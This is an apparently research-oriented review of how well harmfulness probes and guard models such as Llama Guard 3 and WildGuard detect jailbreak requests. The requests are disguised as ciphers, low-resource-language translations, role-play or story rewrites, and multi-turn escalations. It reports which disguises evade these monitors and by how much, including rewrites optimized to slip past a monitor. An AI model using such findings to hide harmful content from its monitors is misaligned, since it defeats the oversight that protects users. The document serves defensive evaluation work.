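Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection and 100 benign ones on matching topics, and wrote all 200 in 19 encodings. Twelve were true ciphers or codes, two changed the order of words or characters, and five were surface encodings, which replace letters with look-alikes or add invisible characters but leave the text largely intact. The researchers tried the probe at two token positions in each of 32 layers and kept the best of the 64 results.

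It was hard to decide when a good AUROC meant that the guard had recovered the content. Zhang and colleagues started with an ordinary permutation test. They shuffled the harmful and benign labels of the encoded prompts 200 times, recorded the best AUROC after each shuffle, and counted an encoding as readable if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced an AUROC at least as high as the true labels did. Almost every encoding passed this test for Llama Guard 3. The researchers then added stricter requirements one at a time.

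| Requirement added | Readable encodings of 19, Llama Guard 3 | Readable encodings of 19, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Length-matched null | 6 | 7 |
| Control floor | 4 | 4 |
| Item-level holdout | 3 | 4 |
| Check on the surrounding text | 3 | 3 |

The largest drop came from controlling for length. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74, so scoring prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. Every encoding preserves this difference in length. Shuffling the labels freely breaks the link between harm and length, so a probe that responds only to length still scores higher on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, and seems to have found harmful content. The length-matched null keeps the link by shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length, so such a probe scores no higher on the true labels.

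Length might also explain why He and colleagues' probes scored around 0.6 instead of 0.5 on ciphers that the model probably could not read. He and colleagues did not test for this.

The control floor accounts for other surface features. Zhang and colleagues asked the base model behind each guard to decode the encoded prompts. Llama Guard 3's base model never succeeded on 12 of the encodings, and WildGuard's never succeeded on 14. Assuming the guards decode no better than their base models, any success the probe has on these encodings must come from something other than decoded content. The researchers set the floor at the probe's mean AUROC on these encodings plus two standard deviations, and required its AUROC on every other encoding to exceed that level.

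In the same test of the base models, only 7 encodings were decodable for Llama Guard 3's base model and 5 for WildGuard's. The ordinary permutation test had passed 17 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard, so at least 10 and 7 of these, respectively, were false positives.

One of these false positives was the most striking result of the researchers' first analysis. For a Caesar cipher, which shifts the alphabet by a fixed number of places, the probe results suggested that Llama Guard 3 had recovered the harmful content of 77% of the prompts, yet the guard blocked none of them. The base model could not write out any of them. Zhang and colleagues warn that when the probe finds a lot of content and the guard blocks nothing, the result is typical of a false positive but also looks like the most publishable discovery.

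The item-level holdout controls for memorization. The encoded test prompts were the same 200 prompts that the probe had been trained on in plain text, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit each of 200 examples individually. If a surface encoding leaves a prompt's activation roughly unchanged, the probe can classify the encoded prompt correctly because it resembles a training example, without having learned anything general about harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted the probe on half of the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits.

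This lowered the best AUROC from 0.985 to 0.845. Memorization had raised the AUROC by 0.15 to 0.24 on several surface encodings, but by almost nothing on the encodings that the base models could not decode. The control floor is based on those encodings, so it could not have revealed the problem.

Each encoded prompt came with a line naming its encoding, so the last check was whether the guards were reacting to that line. For one encoding, WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts when they carried the same line. Its verdicts on that encoding are therefore no evidence that it was responding to harm, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the result.

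### Readable but not blocked

Three encodings remained for each guard. One reverses the order of the words but leaves each word readable, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control. For another, the number of prompts that the probe recognized as harmful but the guard did not block varied so much between random splits that it might be zero. That left one surface encoding, which inserts invisible characters into ordinary text. With this encoding, the probe found harmful content that the guard did not block in, on average, 8 of 100 prompts for Llama Guard 3 and 7 of 100 for WildGuard. Without the item-level holdout, the figures would have been 17 and 23.

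Even these smaller counts should be compared with what chance would produce. Zhang and colleagues count a prompt's content as recovered if its score exceeds that of 75% of the benign prompts in the same encoding, so a quarter of the benign prompts also exceed this threshold. WildGuard failed to block 29 of the 100 harmful prompts. If those 29 had scored like benign prompts, about 7 would have exceeded the threshold, which is the number Zhang and colleagues found. Llama Guard 3 failed to block 17, so about 4 would be expected to exceed it, and 8 did.

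Zhang and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, because a probe that cannot use memorization misses some content. They also acknowledge that false positives would be most common where a guard blocks least. The AUROC of about 0.77 for both guards is better evidence than the counts that some harmful content survives this encoding. But it covers all 200 prompts, and the harmful ones that got past the guards may be those in which the content was weakest.

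The results for true ciphers are even less conclusive. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any cipher, but Zhang and colleagues call these cases unmeasured rather than concluding that the guards could not read the prompts. Their linear probe, applied at two token positions, might have missed content that the guard had spread across several tokens or represented in a form that no weighted sum can detect. The guards probably could not read the ciphers that the base model could not write out, but the study does not establish this.

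Finding content in the activations also does not prove that the guard could have used it for its verdict. Zhang and colleagues propose removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the verdict changes, but they have not done this.

A guard can also miss a harmful request because it cannot decode a prompt that the protected model can. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Fairoze and colleagues, who built prompts that only the protected model, and not a weaker filter, could decode, and got past 14 open guards and four production systems. An activation probe can avoid this failure because it uses whatever meaning the protected model has recovered, but it loses that advantage if the meaning is in a form the probe does not recognize.

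### Would a model that reads ciphers unaided look the same?

He and colleagues obtained their high AUROCs on models they had fine-tuned on whole conversations in cipher. This training teaches a model to handle ciphertext as it handles English, which may encourage it to use the same internal representation for both. A model that picked up ROT13 from web pages has had no such training, and it might decode a request only gradually, as it writes out its reasoning or its answer. The activations on the request itself could then contain little for a harmfulness probe to detect, and the harmful content would first appear in the output.

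The guard models are the closest available evidence on how well a probe works when the model was not taught to read the encoding, and their results are less favourable. The probe on Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.845 on unseen prompts in the surface encoding where it did best, against 0.935 in plain text. If scores followed bell curves, recall at a 1% FPR would fall from 43% to 19%. So a model can recover enough meaning for a frozen probe to rank prompts fairly well, while most of the harmful ones still score below a strict threshold.

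This does not show that probes do worse when a model reads an encoding it wasn't taught than when it reads one it was taught. Zhang and colleagues used benign prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart, and trained their probe on very few examples. Surface encodings also leave most of the text unchanged, so they are a poor stand-in for ciphers that a model has to work out.

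A direct test would need an open model that can write out enciphered requests without fine-tuning. Researchers could then run a frozen plain-text probe on harmful and harmless requests in the same cipher and report recall at the original threshold. Suitable models were hard to find in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku could use ROT13, but only Anthropic has access to its activations, and the four open models tested alongside it failed. Newer open models may succeed, and a developer with a capable closed model could run the probe test on its own system.

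## Does a probe trained on English work in low-resource languages?

A model usually recovers more meaning from a request in Swahili or Amharic than from one in a cipher, but less than from the same request in English. Researchers disagree about how well harmfulness probes work in such low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues argue that the model often still represents harm in a form that a probe trained on English can use, but that the probe's threshold needs adjusting. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda reply that the representation itself gets worse.

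### Refusals and probe scores

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse, a collection of English requests and their machine translations, to 23 languages. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca. Six of the languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1%.

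Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in the low-resource ones. These figures measure the models' own refusals, not detection by a probe. They also overstate the danger somewhat, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. On a multiple-choice test in four of the low-resource languages, the models scored between 23% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. Some of the requests they didn't refuse may therefore be ones they couldn't understand, like the ciphertext in the previous section.

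To test whether the models represented the harm internally, Aziz and colleagues trained a difference-of-averages probe like Schwarz's on the ten high-resource languages combined, using the last token at one middle layer, and tested it on the other languages. AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance in all of them. If scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean about 19% recall at a 1% FPR, so Balani and Panda are too generous in describing the separation as almost as good as in English.

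When Aziz and colleagues added the probe's direction to the model's activations, refusals rose. In low-resource languages, where harmful requests score lower on the probe, the researchers had to add more of the direction before refusals peaked. This suggests that the direction still has its usual effect in those languages, but the requests themselves do not move the activations far enough along it.

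The clearest evidence that activations carry a usable signal in a low-resource language comes from Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic. The model refused 4.4% of the harmful requests, but a classifier built on its activations flagged 83.6% of them, so a monitor can apparently catch requests that the model fails to refuse. The classifier combined ten directions from high-resource languages, and Aziz and colleagues had added 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples to its training data.

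The same kind of classifier did worse on Llama-3.1-8B, where it missed 32% of harmful requests across the six low-resource languages, compared with 15% on Qwen and 9% on Gemma. Aziz and colleagues mostly report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. A classifier that flagged every request in their test set would get an F1 of about 0.70. Averaged over the different numbers of examples they tried, their classifier reached 0.90 on Gemma and 0.82 on Qwen, but only 0.72 on Llama.

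They also found that one or two examples per class often improve the threshold, but they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on those examples. A 1% false positive rate requires a threshold that only one harmless request in a hundred exceeds, and a developer cannot estimate that from one or two harmless requests. It takes hundreds of them in the target language, though these can be ordinary requests.

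Aziz and colleagues' conclusion is narrower than their title. They say that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures, and they acknowledge that some models and languages may need better representations.

### The same languages with harder benign prompts

Balani and Panda suspected that Alpaca's harmless instructions had made the task too easy. They ran two tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy test combined harmful prompts from AdvBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones.

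For each test, they trained logistic regression probes on activations at the last token of the English prompts. They chose the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC in English, then applied that layer's probe to machine translations into nine languages. The table gives the AUROC for English and seven of the nine. The second column shows a measure of translation quality, explained below.

| Language | Translation score | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
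|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

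On Qwen, the probe does nearly as well in Amharic as in English on the easy test. On the hard test, its performance in Amharic is close to chance, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.496 to 0.601, includes 0.5. Its performance in French barely changes. A developer who had tested the probe only against Alpaca would have missed the drop in Amharic.

Balani and Panda's description of the hard test contains an error that could have undermined these results. They call XSTest's 200 contrast prompts harmful, but in the same sentence describe them as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) state in *XSTest* that the 250 ordinary prompts are safe and that the 200 contrast prompts, which they made by minimally editing the safe ones, are unsafe. Balani and Panda's counts of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts match these labels, so the mistake is probably only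 in the wording, though the wording alone cannot prove it.

Balani and Panda write that the two tests differ only in how much surface form reveals the meaning, but the harmful prompts, the probe's training data and the layer also differ. On Qwen, the easy probe uses layer 13 and the hard probe uses layer 23. The table therefore does not show that the same probe fails when the benign prompts get harder. To show that, they would have to run the AdvBench probe on translated XSTest, or add hard benign prompts to the easy test and change nothing else.

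A probe trained on XSTest may also be fragile for reasons unrelated to language. Tsatsos trained such probes in English and tested them on OR-Bench, another English dataset, where their AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84. That is about as low as Balani and Panda's results for Telugu and Swahili. Their probe may therefore do worse on translated prompts partly because what it learned is specific to XSTest.

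The foreign-language test prompts are also translations of the prompts the probe trained on. In the cipher study of content guards, this kind of overlap raised AUROC considerably wherever an encoding left the activations nearly unchanged. It might likewise raise the score on a good French translation but not on a poor Amharic one, which would exaggerate the gap between the two languages. Balani and Panda avoided this problem in their English result by cross-validating. Aziz and colleagues tested on requests they had not used for training.

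### Translation quality and word fragments

A bad translation could lower the AUROC even if the model understood the language well. To check for this, Balani and Panda translated each prompt back into English and compared it with the original using chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all score about 68, so differences in chrF cannot explain why the AUROC on Qwen falls by 0.208 between the easy and hard tests in Telugu, but by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

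Back-translation can miss mistranslations, which matters for XSTest in particular because a fifth of its safe prompts depend on English double meanings or figures of speech. One asks, "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" A word-for-word translation might turn this into a question about an explosion, but translating it back word for word would restore the original English and give a high chrF score. The translated prompt would no longer be clearly benign, and the probe's response to it could be mistaken for a probe error. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes a similar limit of another automatic quality score, which measures adequacy and fluency but not whether a harmful request stays harmful. Nobody has reported a native speaker's review of Balani and Panda's translations.

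Balani and Panda also counted how many tokens each model's tokenizer produces per English word of the original prompt. For Qwen, this ranges from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. A model that receives a word in eight pieces must combine the pieces before it can use the word's meaning, much as it must with ciphertext, and less of that meaning may reach the last token. Languages with more tokens per word tended to lose more AUROC. Hindi is an exception. On Qwen, it has slightly more tokens per word than Amharic (5.34 versus 5.16), but its AUROC falls by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

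They then tried to separate the possible causes with partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third predicts. After accounting for chrF, the correlation between a language's resource level and its loss of AUROC was 0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya. They report p-values of 0.038 and 0.032, but these match a formula that ignores the adjustment for chrF. With the usual correction, the p-values are about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline.

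Also controlling for tokens per word reduced the correlations with resource level to 0.28 and 0.42. The correlation with tokens per word, controlling for the other two factors, was about 0.55 on both models. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with nine languages and two control variables, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.75 to reach significance. The study therefore could not have detected even a fairly strong separate effect of resource level or tokens per word. Only three of its languages are low-resource, and two of those, Telugu and Amharic, also have very many tokens per word. Adding low-resource languages with few tokens per word, and better-resourced ones with many, would help separate the two effects.

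Balani and Panda also quantized both models, rounding their weights to 4 bits each to save memory. This did no visible harm in English, but it might do more harm in languages that the models handle less well. They did not repeat the test at full precision.

### Locally written and culturally adapted prompts

Both studies rely mainly on requests translated from English, but Hausa or Javanese speakers do not phrase requests like translated English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then wrote a second version of each with local idioms and references.

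For each language, Oppong and colleagues computed the same kind of difference between average harmful and safe activations, then measured how much of the English difference reappeared:

retained share = (r_en · r_new) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the difference between harmful and safe prompts in English, and r_new is the same difference in the other language. A retained share of 100% means that harmful and safe prompts in the other language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At layer 16 of three models, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and below zero in six of them for the literal translations. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%.

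Cultural adaptation made much less difference than the change of language. The directions for literal and adapted prompts had a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means identical directions. On Llama, Swahili prompts retained 27.3% of the English signal when literal and 27.7% when adapted. Adaptation usually lowered the retained share slightly for Hausa and Twi, and raised it somewhat for Amharic on Qwen.

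A negative retained share means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average. This is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding of AUROCs well above chance for Amharic and Swahili on the same Qwen and Llama models. A likely reason is that the two papers chose their safe prompts differently. Aziz and colleagues translated the same safe prompts into every language, while Oppong and colleagues took their English ones from a prompt-safety dataset, their Twi ones from a collection of parallel sentences, and those in the other languages from multilingual instruction data. In Oppong and colleagues' data, the difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore also includes whatever distinguishes these sources, which varies by language.

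Some models in this study could barely interpret the prompts. When asked in Twi for a joke that would offend people, Qwen responded in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Oppong and colleagues warn that the tokenizer's fragmentation of Amharic probably distorts their measurements for that language.

Aziz and colleagues obtained better results on IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. Their classifiers missed only 5% to 6% of these prompts, and 2% to 3% of those about region-specific sensitivities. But the harmless prompts were again translations from Alpaca, and a classifier can miss few harmful prompts while wrongly flagging many harmless ones. The best classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless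 prompts passed) of about 0.90 on Qwen and Gemma and 0.71 on Llama. If these classifiers also had the miss rates above, they flagged roughly 15% of harmless prompts on Qwen and Gemma and half on Llama.

Privacy leaks and misleading information were among the hardest harms to detect. Aziz and colleagues point out that prompts about these name the harm less directly than requests about weapons do. This fits Balani and Panda's suspicion that part of what transfers between languages is a response to alarming words.

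### Safety features that languages share

An English probe can work in another language only if the model uses some of the same features for both. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such shared features among individual rows and columns of the attention weights, which they call neurons. They selected neurons that strongly affected the output on jailbreak prompts but not on ordinary ones, then kept those selected in both English and another language. Disabling these shared neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the share of attacks that succeeded in six other languages from 18% to 28% on one benchmark and from 22% to 34% on another. Disabling randomly chosen neurons raised it by at most one percentage point. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B was smaller, about six points.

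This is good evidence that English and other languages share some of the mechanisms behind refusal. It is weaker evidence about low-resource languages such as Amharic, because the six languages include high-resource ones such as Chinese and Korean. It also concerns refusal, which differs slightly from what a harmfulness probe detects, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

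*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports more mixed results for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English refusal direction to the activations cut compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Belarusian, which is close to Russian, compliance fell from 24% to 1%. The English direction therefore influences the model in all three languages, as Aziz and colleagues would expect.

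But harmful and harmless prompts also formed less distinct groups than in English, even though the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. Ivanova measured this with silhouette scores, which are near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. A probe could still work well in these languages, because the silhouette score depends on the whole activation, and groups that mostly overlap can still differ along one direction.

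Ivanova also found that the Bashkir refusal direction was at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where she had extracted the English direction, but matched it better around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the best match came earlier, around layers 20 to 25. A frozen probe reads the layer that worked best in its training language, so it could miss a signal that exists at other layers. The obvious remedy would then be to read another layer rather than to set a new threshold or find a better representation.

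### What each side predicts for recall

Balani and Panda report neither recall nor the scores of the two classes, so their lower AUROCs might reflect missed harmful requests, false alarms on benign ones, or both. Suppose a developer sets a threshold for a 1% FPR on English XSTest, where the AUROC is 0.997. The table uses the bell curves from the first section to show what could then happen with Swahili. The first row assumes, for illustration, that all scores drop by two standard deviations. The other two rows reproduce the measured AUROC of 0.786.

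| Change in Swahili | AUROC | Recall at the English threshold | FPR at the English threshold | Recall after resetting to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes drop equally | 0.997 | 33% | under 0.01% | 94% |
| Only harmful scores drop | 0.786 | 11% | 1% | 11% |
| Only benign scores rise | 0.786 | 94% | 67% | 11% |

The first row shows a pure calibration problem. If the representation has deteriorated, recall at the English threshold may be very poor or perfectly good, depending on which scores moved. Recall at that threshold is therefore not enough to distinguish the two problems, and we also need the false positive rate (FPR) on hard benign prompts in the same language.

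Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages on all three models, which suggests that a probe would miss some of them. They also tested a classifier whose threshold came from high-resource languages alone. Their system strengthened the harmfulness direction in requests that the classifier flagged and removed it from the rest, so the model became more likely to answer a missed request. On Qwen and Gemma, refusals of harmful requests rose in all six low-resource languages, so the threshold still caught many of them. On Llama, refusals fell in all six. In Khmer, they fell from 45% to 25%, then rose to 58% after the researchers added 32 Khmer examples per class. The original classifier had therefore missed harmful Khmer requests that the added examples helped it catch. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, so the experiment does not show how many false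 alarms this change would cause on harder harmless requests.

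## Does a fictional frame hide a harmful request from a probe?

Unlike translation, a fictional frame turns a request into something a character says or does. When Kramár and colleagues tested monitors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, their selected probe missed 8.58% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks and 42.46% of requests that another model had rewritten as narratives. Other researchers have found that a model can still represent a role-played request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it. Both findings can be true because some frames rewrite the request while others still state it directly.

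### What a story changes

Most of the words in the story version of the egg question describe a kitchen, an apprentice cook and her grandmother, and a probe that averages over all tokens includes these words too. A character now asks the question instead of the user, whose own instruction is probably to continue the story. A probe trained on direct questions and commands may rely on their grammar. The prompt may also end with a remark about the story's length, in which case a last-token probe depends on how much of the egg question the model has carried forward to that point.

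The effect of the change in vocabulary is unclear. Tsatsos found that his probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of this advantage on an independent set of prompts.

A fictional frame also changes a request's apparent purpose, which can make the request less harmful. A novelist who asks for a scene in which a burglar opens a lock may get a suspenseful page that would not help anyone open one, so a probe that does not flag this request has made no mistake. A model that rewrites harmful requests as stories may also accidentally drop the harmful part, so researchers have to check that a rewritten request is still harmful before they count a miss.

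### Checking that the harm survives

Kramár and colleagues judged each narrative rewrite by the model's answer instead of the prompt. An automated rater compared that answer with the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The rewrite passed only if its answer was at least as harmful.

This is a sensible design, but automated raters make many errors. *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight ways of judging whether a jailbreak succeeded. It defines success as the model understanding the malicious intent and giving a complete answer. HarmBench's evaluator was right in 79.7% of cases, but only 52.7% of the answers it labelled successful met that definition. Definitions of success also vary. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) examines six widely used evaluators and notes that one may accept an answer that another rejects. Tehabsim and colleagues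 audited labels from two evaluators by hand and concluded that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm, so they interpret their recall as the share of attack prompts detected, not the share of harmful answers prevented. None of these studies tested the Gemini rater, which had the advantage of a baseline answer.

Judging the answer also confuses the harmfulness of the request with that of the response. If the model refuses a harmful request framed as fiction, its answer is harmless, but a monitor should still flag the prompt.

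### Narratives in the Gemini study

Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each plain attack request once, making the attack a natural part of a story. The test set has 431 of these narratives. The training data contained no narratives, and Kramár and colleagues did not use any to set the thresholds.

The selected probe averages token scores over windows of ten tokens, using learned weights, and keeps the highest average. A variant trained the same way keeps the highest-scoring single tokens instead. The linear probe comes in two versions, one that takes the plain mean of the token scores and one that takes the peak of their running average. The prompted models are language models given the request and instructions for detecting misuse.

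| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Narratives missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign multi-turn flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 42.46% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Single-token variant | 8.12% | 22.97% | 22.01% | 11.48% |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 47.56% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, running average | 11.37% | 14.15% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 20.65% | 13.51% | 19.67% |
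| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 33.87% | 20.85% | 13.11% |

Fifteen of the study's 16 monitors missed a larger share of narratives than of plain requests. The exception was a probe that flagged 70% of benign multi-turn conversations.

Nearly all the published miss rates for plain requests and narratives correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 431 (37 and 183 for the selected probe). The two columns therefore probably cover the same requests before and after rewriting, which makes the comparison fairer. But it is unclear whether the researchers removed rewrites that failed the harm check, so some of the 431 narratives may be harmless.

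Prompted Flash also did worse on narratives, either because they are harder for any monitor to judge or because some were no longer harmful. Harmless narratives are unlikely to account for all of the probe's misses, though. Even if all 89 narratives that Flash missed were harmless and the probe missed every one of them, the probe would still have missed 94 of the other 342 (27%), assuming those were all harmful.

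The size of the loss also depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues had earlier chosen thresholds by a rule that gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight. Under that rule, the selected probe missed 16.71% of plain requests and 69.61% of narratives, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 83.06% of narratives. The stricter threshold lowered the selected probe's recall by 8 points on plain requests and 27 on narratives. This suggests that many of the narratives it caught at the lower threshold scored only slightly above it, although the change of rule may also have changed which trained copy of the probe the researchers used.

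The researchers trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. Another hundred runs might have given a different result, and they warn that many of their results have large error bars. The selected probe and its single-token variant differ by 19 points on narratives, but the difference in their overall test error is not statistically significant. The variant also flagged about twice as many harmless security questions (12.75% against 6.71%). Choosing an architecture from the narrative results alone would therefore be risky.

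Kramár and colleagues also suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results in their study. Such errors are likely in cybersecurity because an attacker's request can look almost the same as a defender's.

The test also has no harmless narratives, so we can't tell from it whether a lower threshold would be enough to restore recall.

The narratives were also partly optimized. The researchers had used an automated search to improve the instructions for the rewriting model, and the search rewarded rewrites that got past a monitor and produced a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 20% to 26%. So at least a quarter of the rewrites in that experiment were real misses, but 42.46% may overstate how often the probe would miss harmful requests in stories that people write without such tuning.

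### Intent that emerges over several turns

A user can also hide harmful intent at first and reveal it gradually. In the multi-turn attacks, a synthetic conversation starts with harmless or ambiguous security questions and becomes openly malicious several turns later. The benign conversations cover similar topics but never become malicious. Kramár and colleagues list 320 test conversations, and the published percentages are consistent with 259 attacks and 61 benign conversations.

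The mean-pooled linear probe missed 63.32% of the attacks, far more than it missed in plain form, as one would expect if the harmless early turns lowered the average. The running-average probe missed only 5.41%, but it flagged three-quarters of the benign conversations, so it seems to have responded mostly to the topic of security. The selected probe missed about twice as many attacks as prompted Flash. It also raised fewer false alarms, but the counts are small, since 11.48% of 61 conversations is seven. Unlike narratives, multi-turn attacks did appear in the probes' training data, but they made up only 41 of the 3,175 examples.

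### Harmfulness without refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give a reason to expect better results. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted.

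To check that the two positions carry different information, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm. For harmless requests, adding the direction from the end of the instruction changed the models' answers from no to yes, but adding the direction from the end of the prompt generally did not. So the instruction-end direction affects the models' judgment of harm, while the prompt-end direction mainly affects whether they refuse.

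They then built a detector from the instruction position. It compares an activation with the average harmful and average harmless activations, and combines the results over all layers. They tested it on prompts that had already jailbroken each model:

| Prompts the model had accepted | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request inserted in a template | 100% detected | 100% | 53.5% |
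| Harmful request rewritten persuasively | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Harmful request without a frame | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

On the two Llama models, the detector caught every request inside a template but missed many that had been reworded. On Qwen2, it caught fewer of the templated requests than of the reworded ones. But it caught 53.5% of requests in templates and 54.6% of requests with no frame, so the template may not be the cause of those misses. As with the all-harmful cipher benchmark, the table has no harmless requests in the same templates, so the detector may have reached 100% on the Llama models by responding to the template rather than to the harmful request.

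### The same request inside and outside a role-play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, fixed this problem by putting harmful requests and their benign twins into the same four role-play frames, which left the requests themselves unchanged. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote the twins, much like Schwarz's matched pairs. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the frames lowered average refusal rates from between 41% and 99% to at most about 10%.

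They measured how much of the difference between harmful and benign requests remained when the requests were framed as fiction, using the same kind of retained share that Oppong and colleagues computed for languages. The figures below come from late layers of three models on AdvBench.

| Where they measured | Retained share, model stopped refusing | Retained share, model still refused |
|---|---|---|
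| Tokens of the request | 75–80% | – |
| Formatting tokens just before the answer | 9–14% | 26–30% |

Most of the difference therefore remains at the request but disappears by the start of the answer. This is largely true even when the model still refuses. In the Llama and Qwen models, the framed prompts also lacked a standard system message that the unframed ones had, which might have contributed. But Gemma had no system message in either condition and shows the same pattern (80% and 11%).

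These differences between averages do not give a probe's recall. As a rough illustration, suppose that a probe separates harmful from benign unframed requests by three standard deviations, as in the first section's example, and that only the separation changes. If the developer resets the threshold on framed benign requests, recall at a 1% FPR falls from 75% to 50% when 78% of the difference remains, and to 2% when 12% remains. Without a reset, the result could be better or worse, because a frame may shift harmful and benign scores together, and subtracting one average from the other cancels out any such shift.

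### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that some frames reword the request and others leave it intact. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreaks that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness direction active and suppressed the refusal direction. Prompts that reworded the request did the opposite, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. The Gemini narratives are rewrites, so by this pattern they should weaken the harmfulness signal, while the role-play frames of Chowdhury and colleagues leave every word of the request in place. However, the two directions do not fully explain when the model complies, since it complied with the reworded requests even though its refusal direction was active.

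A probe that reads only the last formatting token may mostly detect whether the model is about to refuse, so it may miss a harmful request when role-play keeps the model from refusing. This cannot directly explain the Gemini results, because those probes scored tokens throughout the prompt. Averaging across tokens could still explain part of them. If only a few tokens in a story reveal the harm, an average would dilute them, which would fit the better recall of the single-token variant.

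The choice of layer might also matter. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in late layers, so a probe at a middle layer could pick up some refusal along with harmfulness. The Gemini probes used a layer halfway through the model, but nobody has reported whether Gemini has the same structure. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that harmful prompts move steadily further along the harm direction between layers 8 and 32, while benign ones stay near zero on average. The paper argues that the model needs this depth to work out a concealed intent, but it averaged over a general sample of harmful prompts instead of comparing framed and unframed versions.

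The domain and the training data also differ. AdvBench requests are usually blatant, whereas the Gemini probes had to distinguish attacks from ordinary security work and were trained without narratives. Testing probes trained with and without narratives on the same requests, in both kinds of frame, would show how much each difference contributes.

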